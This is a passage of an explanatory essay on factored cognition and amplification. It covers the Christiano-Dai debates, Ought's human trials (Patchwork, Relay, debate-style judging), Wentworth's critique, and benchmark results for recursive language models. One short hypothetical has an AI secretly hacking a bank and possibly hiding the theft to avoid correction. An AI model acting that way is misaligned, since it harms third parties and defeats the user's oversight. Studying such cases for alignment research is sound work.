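Christiano acknowledged that working through the whole tree would be exponentially slow. If workers try every division of an n-word sentence and never reuse an answer, they ask 3ⁿ⁻¹ questions about what phrases mean. That is 81 questions for the sentence about the sheep and about 1.16 billion for Dai's 20-word sentence.

Most of these questions are repeats. A sentence of n words contains only n(n + 1)/2 different phrases, so the first sentence has 15 and the second has 210. With memoization, the workers who handle Dai's sentence must consider 1,330 divisions. If each part has three plausible meanings, they must judge about 12,000 combinations.

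That would be manageable if each judgement took one call, but many would need their own tree of calls. Christiano's workers would consider what a meaning implies, how else somebody could have expressed it, and how likely anyone was to want to say it, and none of these questions has an obvious stopping point.

His main reply was that the tree is supposed to be enormous, since a trained model stands in for most of it. He required that learning all the subtasks not be much harder than learning the original task. This answers the objection about size if models can learn the subtasks.

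### Does somebody have to write the knowledge down?

Dai doubted that people add much to a scheme like this. If they can't use or examine their own feel for language, they have to follow explicit instructions, like "human transistors" in a computer. In that case, why not program the computer directly? The only way Dai could see for the workers to match the best machine translator was to imitate its neural network step by step, without using anything they knew about the two languages.

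Saunders replied that the limit on reading applies only while the workers are answering. Before that, AI researchers could spend a long time training them, writing a manual and looking for questions that might mislead them. Dai found it hard to imagine training that would let such workers reliably detect ambiguity without amounting to "execute this hand-coded algorithm".

Saunders also argued that people are easier to prepare than programs. A person can say what a sentence would mean if one of its words had a particular sense, while a program would first need a dictionary. Dai pointed out that dictionaries exist and aren't very expensive to make. Christiano answered that people could do the same for grammatical phrases of up to ten words.

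That is a good reply because workers can contribute knowledge that nobody has written down, as F did with the sheep. Saunders estimated earlier that ten words of typical English allow about 10⁸ possibilities. At 30 seconds each, one person would need more than 400 working years to write an entry for every one, yet a fluent speaker can deal with any of them on request. Workers still can't contribute knowledge that they would recall only in response to something longer than the window.

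Christiano saw two advantages over ordinary programming. People who see small inputs can still express much more than hand-written code, and, more importantly, amplification with training could make a very slow algorithm competitive. Dai observed that the second advantage doesn't require a person, since an algorithm could take the worker's place. Christiano largely agreed. He thought that if amplification worked, there was about a 50% chance it would use explicit rules that people understood and a 50% chance it would use a messier set learned from people.

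### Tracing a wrong translation

Suppose the system tells a customer that the sheep left a writing tool behind, and the customer complains. A neural network can learn from the complaint through backpropagation, which calculates how each connection contributed to the error. Dai asked what the equivalent would be in a call tree, where the human's behaviour is fixed.

Saunders suggested starting at the top, where the right answer is now known. A worker asks how each helper's reply would have to change to make the final answer more correct, then repeats the question one level down. In the table, C's reply included the right meaning, so F made the mistake. If E had listed only the writing tool, C's reply would have lacked the right meaning, and the search would have continued through C to E.

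This works for the sheep because each reply is clearly right or wrong. Dai described a harder case in which one large subtree estimates how likely meaning A is and another does the same for meaning B. If the system gives B a 55% chance and A is correct, the cause may be many slightly wrong estimates rather than a single wrong step, and changing any of several might have reversed the result. A programmer debugging translation software can sense whether each intermediate result is reasonable. Low-bandwidth workers can't rely on that sense because they would need to see more of the text.

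Saunders thought the search could visit each call once, so one pass would take about as much work as the original run. Like backpropagation, it could adjust every reply a little and might need several passes. But it's often impossible to make a small change to a reply in words, and testing combinations of changes quickly becomes impractical. Twenty replies with two options each allow more than a million combinations.

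After the search finds the cause, the cause still has to be fixed. Saunders proposed storing background knowledge where workers can look it up. In his example, a system finds no notes about a vase and breaks it. The system then records that vases are breakable, and next time a worker finds the note and takes more care. This is a reasonable way to add a missing fact, if a worker knows to look for it.

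Recording corrections is less helpful when the workers lack a whole concept. Dai's example was implicature, the linguists' term for what a speaker suggests without saying it. If none of the workers had this concept, the system would have to invent it before it could record a useful correction. Running the same question several times wouldn't help either, because every worker would lack the concept.

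Christiano didn't expect to trace errors this way. He preferred to add each failure to a store of experience and trust the system to use it to make better decisions. He wanted the system to make fewer errors than a comparable model trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), not to correct them in the same way. When Dai asked how the system would find a good way to use that experience, Christiano said that some trial and error was unavoidable. For example, someone who sees only the inputs and outputs of a hidden random circuit of 20 gates can, at some point, only guess and check.

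But he had also warned that searching for trees that happen to work well brings back the usual problems of machine learning. So none of the replies gives a general way to trace errors, and Dai's objection still applies to any task where people can't easily check the intermediate answers.

### When the explicit route is harder to learn

Even a correct decomposition may be a bad way to train a model. To translate through explicit meanings, a model must first learn to analyse grammar and compare interpretations. Dai noted in 2018 that machines could already learn to translate, but knew of none that could learn to apply linguistics well enough to translate that way. Current language models can translate a sentence, explain its grammar and list the senses of a word, so translation is now a weaker example of this problem.

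Dai's other example, predicting a property of a molecule, doesn't depend on language. A model might learn to do this from measurements, while workers who know quantum mechanics would split the task into the steps of a simulation. Learning those steps could be much harder than learning to predict the property. If the workers don't know quantum mechanics, they would first have to discover it.

Christiano accepted that amplification can't rely on subtasks that are too hard for the model to learn. He replied that workers don't have to simulate the molecule and can use whatever pattern lets the ordinary model predict it. Sometimes that pattern will be a rule that works for no reason anyone can see. A well-meaning human assistant who noticed a reliable pattern but couldn't explain it would have to use it in the same way.

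This reply keeps the scheme competitive but gives up much of the benefit of small steps, because it relies on rules with no visible reasoning to check. Christiano said such rules would need a separate safety argument. Dai asked why the overseer shouldn't simply train an extra model on the measurements and use it as a tool. Christiano agreed that the final design might look like that, though he thought there were more natural ways to combine the two.

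### From translation to helpfulness

Dai's larger concern was corrigibility, which the post describes roughly as being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. A person who receives a request uses a lot of experience to work out what the other person wants and would object to. Much of this experience is as hard to put into words as a translator's skill. If the workers who divide up a request see only small pieces of it, they may all try to help and still produce something the user would hate.

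Another commenter gave the example of an awkward friend who goes on a date with clever replies written on slips of paper. It's easy to explain why he should stop doing that, but hard to explain the mistake in a way that would also prevent his next one. Christiano accepted that people have a lot of implicit knowledge, but didn't think this proved that an AI system must share it to be safe.

Christiano's reply depended on separating bad intentions from mistakes. Dai imagined asking an AI system to make money and finding that it had secretly hacked a bank, because it didn't know that the user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence that a capable system could probably avoid. It would have been a failure of corrigibility if the system had hidden the theft to stop the user from correcting it. He hoped to start with workers who never do that, and to improve their understanding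 of users through amplification. Dai later added a note to the post saying that Christiano used "corrigibility" differently.

The distinction counters the claim that splitting up tasks must make the system work against its user. It doesn't show that the system would understand the user well enough to be useful, and Christiano said he wasn't optimistic about finding workers who were already good at this.

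They would have to learn much of it from outside, as they would French. Dai argued that this only moves the problem. If the system asks human experts long questions, it may expose them to the corrupting messages that small windows are meant to keep out. If it asks only short questions, the experts can't use their full knowledge either. Christiano had already admitted that using outside knowledge trades benefits against risks, but hoped to keep that tradeoff separate from training the workers. Dai was uncertain enough to want experiments, and sent the post to Andreas Stuhlmüller at Ought, hoping Ought would run some.

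## Ought's prototypes and trials with human workers

Ought also spent much of 2018 building software to run experiments. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the aim as finding out whether people can solve hard problems by combining many small contributions from workers who don't know the big picture. By July, Ought had released two open-source prototypes. Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber built Mosaic, a web app for trees of questions and answers with pointers. Ben Weinstein-Raun built Patchwork, a command-line program, to work out the underlying concepts before anyone put more effort into an app.

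Neither prototype includes meta-execution. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces* postpones it because, at first, choosing each ordinary step would take a lot of extra work, and that work would go well only if the basic system already ran smoothly. Without meta-execution, however, stored answers can never fully replace people in new situations.

### Patchwork's contexts and commands

A Patchwork user sees one context at a time. A context is a view of a stored workspace, and it shows the question, a scratchpad for notes, the sub-questions so far and a pointer to an earlier workspace. In Ought's *Patchwork*, locked pointers appear only as labels, such as `$12`, while unlocked pointers appear with their content, as in `[$1: Hello, world]`. The question, the notes and the sub-questions start out unlocked. Each sub-question also comes with two locked pointers, one to its answer (such as `$a1`) and one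 to the workspace that produced the answer (such as `$w1`).

The user has four commands. "Ask" sends a sub-question, "scratch" replaces the notes, "unlock" expands a pointer, and "reply" answers the question. A command leaves the current context unchanged and leads to a successor context that shows the new note, sub-question or content. A scheduler assigns contexts to users, so the person who asks a sub-question may not be the one who continues from there.

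Suppose the question is whether the list b, a, c, d is in alphabetical order. Each list consists of a first item and a pointer to the rest. The table shows one way to answer. Each pointer has the same name throughout.

| Command | What the user gets | Wait? |
|---|---|---|
| unlock `$1` | `[$1: $2 $3]`, a first item and the rest | No |
| unlock `$3` | `[$3: $4 $5]`, so there is a second item | No |
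| ask "does `$2` come before `$4`?" | a locked answer, `$a1` | No |
| ask "is the list `$3` sorted?" | a locked answer, `$a2` | No |
| ask "are `$a1` and `$a2` both yes?" | a locked answer, `$a3` | No |
| reply `$a3` | nothing further to do | No |

This user finishes before anyone has compared two letters, because lazy evaluation lets them put a locked answer into another question before that answer exists.

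The wait comes later, when somebody has to decide whether both answers are yes. That person unlocks `$a1`, and Patchwork holds the successor context until another user has compared b with a and replied "no". One "no" is enough to decide, so nobody needs to unlock `$a2` or look at c and d. If the first user had unlocked `$a1` right after asking for it, the whole run would have stopped until the comparison was done.

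Passing on unfinished answers can go wrong if an answer never arrives. A later worker might then receive the question "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?" Ought considered preparing one successor for success and another for failure, continuing with the more likely one, and going back if the guess was wrong. Computer processors similarly guess which branch of a program will run next.

### Stored answers and the trouble with budgets

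The scheduler also memoizes users' commands, on the assumption that people always respond to the same text in the same way. In the example, the question about the rest of the list has the same form as the original question. Once a user has entered the six commands, Patchwork can repeat them for every longer list, so people only have to handle the end of a list and new pairs of letters.

Affable, a later prototype that Derek Elkins wrote in Haskell, shows how far such reuse can go. Elkins used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. Ought reported in December 2018 that answering the question "What does [expression] evaluate to?" for two short expressions was enough to automate the evaluation of all others, including ones that run forever. Affable can export the stored decisions as readable code, which Elkins checked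 to confirm that the learned procedure was correct. This is strong evidence that a few human decisions can support unlimited computation, but Elkins knew the right procedure before he started.

Patchwork has no budgets, so without a special check its automation could in principle repeat itself forever. A budget that shrinks with every call would make the check unnecessary, but it would also make stored answers much less useful. If workers can see the budget, contexts that differ only in budget count as different, so the same question asked with every budget from 1 to 1,000 would need a thousand separate decisions.

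Ought lists three remedies. The first is to show only the nearest power of ten, which reduces those thousand contexts to four, but workers then can't tell a budget of 400 from one of 2,000. The second is to hide the budget behind a pointer, so that workers who need to know it can ask. The third is to replace exact matching with a model that predicts when a difference in budget doesn't matter.

### A new worker at every step

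Ought preferred to bring in a new worker after every sub-question because nobody can pause or copy a person who is waiting for an answer. It also considered having the first worker write a simple program that combines the replies when they arrive. This removes the wait, but then no person can look at the replies and change the approach.

Workers are easy to replace in Patchwork because each successor context contains everything the next worker is supposed to know. The scheduler can set aside a context that is on hold and give its user other work.

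Ought wanted workspaces to stay open after a worker's first reply, because a bad answer is hard to repair once its workspace is closed. A workspace could begin with "I don't know", and later workers could improve the answer one small edit at a time. After each edit, the system would mark other workspaces that depended on the answer for review. Patchwork doesn't allow such edits, so a worker who realises that a question was badly phrased has to ask a new one, perhaps with a pointer to the earlier work so that helpers can reuse it.

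### Ninety seconds per workspace

By July 2018, Ought had run only informal trials in which one person played every part. It planned a test with about five people and a human manager to hand out the work. Managing the work by hand was harder than expected, so the developer Zak Miller added an automatic scheduler to Mosaic. The scheduler kept two people from working on the same workspace and scheduled sub-questions before the questions that depended on them.

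In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions with Mosaic. Each had seven to ten participants from organisations such as OpenAI and MIRI, an AI safety research institute. They answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, in six of the sessions. Workers usually had 90 seconds per workspace, except in the last session.

A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, and the gap is larger in person-hours if several people were working at once. The participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted, though Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. The sessions took about 50 hours of participants' time, including time spent discussing strategy and software problems.

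The time limit caused some of the difficulty by making people rush. Ought became more interested in limiting how much workers could read and write, for example to 400 characters each way, and letting them think for longer. Participants also lacked shared rules for basic matters, such as whether to use their whole time budget or return any time they couldn't use.

To save time, Ought added "oracles", people who had the full background and an unlimited budget. They answered the sub-questions that clearly could be split up, so the other participants could concentrate on the doubtful ones. However, somebody has to judge in advance which parts are easy.

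Ought concluded that dividing up the work was "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Stuhlmüller later explained that these early trials were meant to improve the setup, which changed a lot from week to week, not to collect data on whether the idea worked.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

The Relay trials kept the time limit but dropped the tree. From September to November 2018, volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of problems that need both mathematics and programming. Each player worked for ten minutes in a shared notes document and a code editor, then passed both to someone who hadn't seen the problem. Goldhaber and Evans (2020) estimate in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

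The 103 volunteers worked for 48 hours in total and solved four of the 40 problems they started. They solved so few partly because they started so many. The average problem received only 72 minutes of work, about as much as a single person might have needed, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans say only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than one person working alone.

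One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read them. The player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players labelled or crossed out parts of the notes to show what could be skipped, and others spent their turns tidying up.

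The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total. It probably failed because of a single wrong line of code, which nobody found. To find it, a player would have had to understand both the problem and the program within ten minutes. On another problem, the players' answer was off by only one part in a hundred million, but it still didn't count as correct.

Relay had no pointers to hide parts of the work, so each new player faced all of the notes, which grew with every turn. The trial is therefore better evidence about passing a growing document by value than about a system in which workers open only what they need. Ought also noted that some players couldn't have solved the problems alone, which makes it hard to tell how many failures were due to the division of work.

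### From doing the task to judging the answer

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking participants to divide up a task and began asking them to divide up the evaluation of someone else's answer. For example, instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, a participant might decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to a request for those nouns.

There were several reasons for the change. If an expert or a trained model can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce that ability through small steps, as long as somebody can judge the results. Judging an answer is also often easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku. Dividing up any interesting task had also required extremely large trees. Finally, evaluations can serve as a reward for training because they show which of two imperfect attempts is better, while a demonstration only shows a model what to do.

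The new trials used music reviews from the website Pitchfork. A judge chose between two answers to a question, such as what the reviewer thought of an album, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to make a false answer look right. Neither could misquote the text.

The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding. Both experts answered each question, and a different judge used the same procedure to decide which answer was honest. The process ended only when judges chose without asking any more questions.

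Ought couldn't show that this worked reliably. One tree ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and still didn't produce a decision on the original question. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest. That made it possible to finish a tree, but the result depended on the experts choosing a branch that decided the original question.

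Ought had also hoped that participants would discover good strategies by trying to win. But many of the strategies they found depended on the rules of the game or the kind of text, and wouldn't have helped with open-ended questions outside the game. Ought concluded that a few people with some background in logic and probability would have to develop strategies full-time. Even skilled participants made careless mistakes, so Ought planned to give each subtask to several people and combine their answers.

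### How often judges agreed on a single step

The next trial was simpler, with arguments prepared in advance and no more than two levels. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the argument.

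Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence shown. Judges of the top step assumed that the subclaims were true. The claim passed only if the judges' combined estimate was high enough for every step. At least four people judged each step, and Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 complete arguments.

The table gives the best results at each depth, using settings Ought chose to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true. The totals for the first two rows include two arguments that lacked enough judgements at the second level.

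| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges who saw evidence did better than judges who saw only the claim, so they could recognise some bad arguments one step at a time. But the trial couldn't show that the second level helped. The results also depended heavily on the threshold and the rule for combining estimates, such as taking the lowest or the middle one, and Ought chose both after seeing the data. With the middle estimate and a threshold of 75%, only 55% of the results were correct.

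The settings mattered so much because participants often disagreed about single steps, with some finding a step almost certain and others finding it very unlikely. On average, they leaned towards believing what they read, even when the expert had written a false claim. When every step must pass, modest doubts add up quickly. If judges independently accept each sound step 80% of the time, an argument with four sound steps passes only 41% of the time, which is about the share of true claims that passed in the trial.

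Some errors came from the small window. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. A reader of the whole review would have known that the critic meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence was spread across it and the rebuttal had room for only 200 characters. Dai had worried about this kind of loss in translation.

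True claims could fail for a similar reason. One review praised a film through a paragraph of description in which no single sentence was clearly positive. Larger trees might convey this effect, but Ought hadn't tested them.

Other errors came from steps that were still too complicated. For eight of the nine false claims that passed under one setting, judges overlooked a missing piece of evidence. Rebuttals often couldn't point this out because they had to consist of quotations, which can't show that something is absent.

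The results may not carry over to other claims. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited small trees. Some participants also judged more than one step of the same argument. Ought had planned deeper trees and much longer texts, but it ended these trials at the end of 2019 and turned to Elicit, which began as a forecasting tool. Stuhlmüller describes Ought's later work on splitting up research questions for language models as a natural continuation of the human trials.

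### Wentworth's case against dividing problems

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that nobody should have expected the human trials to succeed. He called his essay a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered view was kinder.

Wentworth's main evidence came from ordinary working life. HCH resembles an infinite bureaucracy, and real bureaucracies work badly even though most people in them are decent and trying to help. In his view, they fail because coordination and good ways of dividing work between people are scarce. For example, a business owner and a lawyer usually write a worse contract together than an owner who knows contract law would write alone. Solving such problems would be very profitable, yet no general solution exists.

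He thought Relay confirmed this. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, that people repeated one another's work, and that eventually somebody would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in one turn. The published account supports the complaint about the notes, but it also describes a problem, Prize Strings, on which three successive attempts built on one another and reached the right answer.

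Wentworth accepted that people can divide some work very well, as assembly lines show. He objected that an alignment scheme needs to divide nearly every problem it meets, including all the subproblems, and a single one that people can't divide properly could ruin the result. He added that a large tree of workers could spread bad ideas even if everyone meant well. If a worker far down replies with a false message that is urgent and persuasive, others may pass it upwards because it is persuasive, and the most persuasive messages in the whole tree would reach the top.

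### Replies to Wentworth

Rohin Shah replied that the workers in an amplification scheme, unlike office staff, would be copies of one model trained to do the task, without careers or departments to protect. Developers could also work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy, while an organisation has to train each employee separately. The trees could also be vastly larger than an organisation. If each agent can ask two sub-questions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a group of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰.

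Wentworth found the point about procedures convincing, but said that if so much depended on it, proposals should make it more central and researchers should test it on people now. He found the point about size less convincing, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

Dai was also sceptical of HCH, but he doubted the comparison with companies for another reason. Economists usually attribute the inefficiency of organisations to their members' different interests, and copies of one person would mostly share the same interests. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who broadly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. This is a fair answer to the claim that shared goals are enough, but it doesn't show how the same people would have done with a well-rehearsed procedure.

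The trials are also weaker evidence than Wentworth suggested. Relay players were mostly new to the task, the Mosaic sessions lasted an hour, and the arguments in the 2020 trial had about four steps each. Mosaic and Relay didn't reuse stored answers, so participants did by hand much of the repetitive work that Patchwork could have automated.

Another commenter pointed out that Ought deliberately chose hard problems. It looked for tasks where success would support a case for safety, not tasks where failure would rule the approach out. Before anyone played Relay, Shah had predicted that a very hard puzzle would take more than 50 times as long in ten-minute turns, or over 250 hours of work, so the failure didn't change his mind. He had been more hopeful about a 45-minute problem.

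These replies make the poor results less damaging, but they also make the idea harder to test. If it works only with huge trees and well-trained workers, no affordable trial with people can show that it works. The commenter agreed that a demonstration with a few people was unlikely without additional tricks.

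## Recursive language models: the prompt as a variable

Large trees of human workers were too expensive for Ought to test, but a language model can make hundreds of calls for less than a dollar. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a way for a model to answer questions about texts far larger than its context window. A program keeps the text in a variable, which is a named value, and the model writes code that searches the text or sends parts of it to other models. The variable works as a pointer because its name stays short however long the text is.

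Recursive language models were built to handle long documents, not to make AI systems safer. But their tests, extended in May 2026, measure things that were only guessed at in the alignment designs, such as how much a pointer helps and how much the extra calls cost.

### The loop

The worker at the top is called the root model, and it works in a Python session, where it can run code and see the results before writing more. A run goes like this:

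1. A program stores the prompt in a variable and gives the session a function for asking another model a question.
2. The root model receives the prompt's length, a short piece of its beginning and instructions for reaching the rest.
3. The root model writes code. The session runs it and keeps any new variables.
4. The program adds the code to the root model's history, together with a shortened copy of whatever the code printed.
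5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the root model names a final answer, which may be the contents of a variable.

Shortening the printed text makes the root model's window fill more slowly. If each turn adds at most c tokens to a window of K tokens, the root model gets about K/c turns. With GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens and 5,000 tokens per turn, that is about 54 turns. Each turn can still start thousands of calls.

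In one run, GPT-5 had to find out who won a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. The variable held 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. GPT-5's first block of code searched the documents for words such as "festival" and the names of likely dishes, and printed the text around each match. One match looked promising, so GPT-5 sent that document to a helper, which found the winner's name. Two more calls confirmed the name.

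The run cost 7.9 cents. Having GPT-5-mini, the smaller helper model, read all the documents once would have cost about two dollars, but a keyword search replaced nearly all of that reading.

The root model handles the text by reference, but the helpers usually receive it by value. When the root model calls a helper on a slice, Python copies the slice into the message, so it has to fit in the helper's context window. In the standard version, helpers are ordinary models without their own Python session. Zhang and colleagues call this a recursion depth of one. At greater depths, a helper can run the whole loop itself, with its slice stored in a new variable. Recursion depth counts only levels of helpers, so a single level may contain thousands of calls that run one after another.

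### Three differences from ordinary agents

Many agent systems also let a model run code, search files and call other models. Zhang and colleagues argue that three details make their loop more powerful.

A recursive language model starts with only a pointer to the user's prompt, while an ordinary agent starts with the whole prompt in its context window. The ordinary agent can search outside files, but if the prompt itself doesn't fit, the system has to shorten it first.

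An ordinary agent also writes its final answer word by word, so the answer can't be longer than the model's output limit. A recursive language model can instead return a variable that its code has built. In one run, Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, asked helpers to sort 787 questions by type. It then found 131 users who met a condition, and a short loop listed all 8,515 pairs of those users.

The most important difference from an ordinary agent is that a recursive language model can call helpers from inside a loop. An ordinary agent has to write out each request, which limits it to a few at a time, whereas a few lines of looping code can send 3,000 questions to 3,000 helpers. As with the stored decisions in Patchwork, the root model decides once how to treat a slice, and the code applies that decision to every slice.

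### Results on four kinds of question

The main tests use four sets of tasks:

- **CodeQA** has multiple-choice questions about large software projects.
- **BrowseComp-Plus** has 150 questions that each require combining facts from several of 1,000 documents.
- **OOLONG** has 50 tasks about long lists of general-knowledge questions. The model has to decide what type of answer each question calls for, such as a number or a place, and then compare the totals.
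- **OOLONG-Pairs** has 20 tasks that ask for every pair of users whose questions meet certain conditions.

The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per task in brackets where Zhang and colleagues report it. The OOLONG-Pairs score penalises both missing and wrong pairs.

| Method, using GPT-5 | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
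| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Agent with code and sub-calls, prompt in window | 24.0 ($0.06) | 0.0 | 40.0 ($0.85) | 28.4 ($1.11) |
| Summarising agent | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode (a coding agent), prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive language model, depth one | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

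GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents didn't fit in its context window. The window's size limit doesn't explain its score of 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the prompt took up only about an eighth of the window.

Other methods can also keep the prompt outside the window. OpenCode did slightly better than the recursive language model on two of the tasks when it received the prompt as a file. The recursive language model had a large lead only on OOLONG-Pairs.

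Zhang and colleagues report many gains as relative percentages, which can make them look larger than they are. For example, they say the method beat the plain models on OOLONG by 28.4% and 33.3%. GPT-5 rose from 44 to 56 and Qwen3-Coder from 36 to 48, a gain of 12 points each. (The 28.4% matches the earlier version's score of 56.5.) Likewise, the lead of "over 29%" over the summarising agent on BrowseComp-Plus is 20.8 points.

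The comparisons also mix different models. The recursive language model used GPT-5-mini for its helpers, while the summarising agent used the smaller GPT-5-nano for its summaries. In a check on 20 tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that using GPT-5 for the summaries instead made little difference.

### What the variable adds and what the sub-calls add

To separate the two parts, Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without sub-calls. The root model could still search and print parts of the variable, but it couldn't call another model to read any of it.

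| Model and task | No sub-calls | Depth one | Depth two | Depth three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
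| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, the variable and the code account for almost all of GPT-5's gain, because a keyword search can find the few documents that matter. On OOLONG, by contrast, GPT-5 scored 36 without sub-calls, below the 44 it reached by reading the list directly. A program can't tell from keywords alone whether a question asks for a place or a person, so a model has to read each question. Adding sub-calls raised the score by 20 points.

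It's harder to say what produced the gain on OOLONG-Pairs. The agent with the prompt in its window scored 28.4, so being able to run code helps even without a pointer. But OpenCode had both code and a file to point to, and scored only 4.8. The recursive language model without sub-calls scored 43.9, possibly because it can return a long list from a variable. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this separately.

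The OOLONG-Pairs tasks also require less work from the helpers than the name suggests. Zhang and colleagues describe the work as growing with the number of pairs, but the conditions apply to individual users. In the run with 131 users, the helpers classified each question separately and the code formed the pairs. Looking for contradictions between witness statements would be much harder, because a helper would have to read both statements in each pair together.

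On two tasks, Qwen3-Coder did better without sub-calls than with them at depth one. The difference on BrowseComp-Plus is only two questions out of 150, and it disappears at depth two. On CodeQA, the score keeps falling as the depth increases. Zhang and colleagues blame syntax errors, which Qwen3-Coder makes more often than GPT-5. At greater depths the helpers also write code, so they can make the same errors.

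Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* and found a different pattern. Sub-calls helped Qwen3-Coder on all three benchmarks they tried, including CodeQA, where its score rose from 53.8 to 59.8. But GPT-5 did better without sub-calls on CodeQA (65.2 against 59.5) and BrowseComp-Plus (89.7 against 86.0). CodeQA has only 50 tasks, so a change in three answers can shift the score by six points, and random variation could explain much of the disagreement.

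Sub-calls helped both models on OOLONG in both studies. They seem most useful when a model has to read and judge nearly every item, and much less useful when a search can find the relevant passages.

### A cheap median and an expensive tail

The median run of a recursive language model cost less than the median call to the plain model, but a few runs were far more expensive. On OOLONG with GPT-5, runs cost 43 cents on average, with a standard deviation of 85 cents. In the expensive runs, the root model often struggled to find an answer and kept trying.

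Qwen3-Coder's run with the 131 users shows how this can happen. It had the list of pairs ready in a variable after its first step. It checked the list, started again with new sub-calls and repeated the process five times. In the end, it ignored the variable and wrote out a wrong answer from its own context window. The run cost $1.12.

The number of calls also depends heavily on the model. GPT-5 typically used about ten sub-calls on a task where Qwen3-Coder used hundreds or thousands. Zhang and colleagues had to add a warning to Qwen3-Coder's instructions, telling it to put about 200,000 characters into each call. It still sometimes planned one call for every line of a list. In one such run, a block of code stopped after the first 1,000 of 3,182 questions even though the task forbade estimates, but the answer was still correct.

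The runs were slow because the program made the calls one after another, even when they were independent. If each call takes a second, 3,000 calls take 50 minutes in sequence but half a minute with 100 running at once. Zhang and colleagues expect that running calls in parallel would remove most of the delay.

A recursive language model may not be worth using for short prompts. In tests with prompts of different lengths, it consistently beat GPT-5 only above about 16,000 tokens. Alizadeh and colleagues found that it often did worse than the plain model on prompts shorter than 131,000 tokens. It did relatively well on code and structured data, and less well on long dialogues and documents, where the meaning depends on the whole text.

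### Summaries lose what a pointer keeps

The usual alternative is to replace older text with a summary when an agent's context window fills up. This passes content by value in compressed form, and later steps can't recover anything the summary left out. With a pointer, the original remains available, so a worker can go back to it for details.

The idea was familiar in alignment research. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, published in 2021 by Wu and colleagues, including Christiano, a model summarised the sections of a book and then summarised those summaries until only one remained. This is a sensible way to produce a general summary, which has to leave out most details anyway. It's a poor way to count how many times a character lies, because the summary of chapter three is written before it's clear which remarks will matter.

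The test results fit this explanation. The summarising agent raised GPT-5's score on CodeQA from 24 to 58 and on BrowseComp-Plus from zero to 70.5, since many answers depend on a few passages. On OOLONG, where answers depend on nearly every line, it raised the score by only two points, and on OOLONG-Pairs the score didn't improve. Summarising can also cost more. With Qwen3-Coder on BrowseComp-Plus, the summarising agent cost $8.98 per question and scored 38.0, while the recursive language model cost $0.84 and scored 44.7.

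*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* adds a theoretical reason by proving that recursive calls have an advantage even over methods that summarise within a single sequence.

Prime Intellect, a company that trains recursive language models, says the method avoids information loss because it never summarises the context. This is true of the loop itself, but the root model can still choose to summarise. In one example from Zhang and colleagues' instructions to GPT-5, the root model asks helpers to summarise each section of a document, then answers the question from those summaries. The full text remains in the variable in case the summaries lack detail.

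### More attempts, deeper trees and stronger helpers

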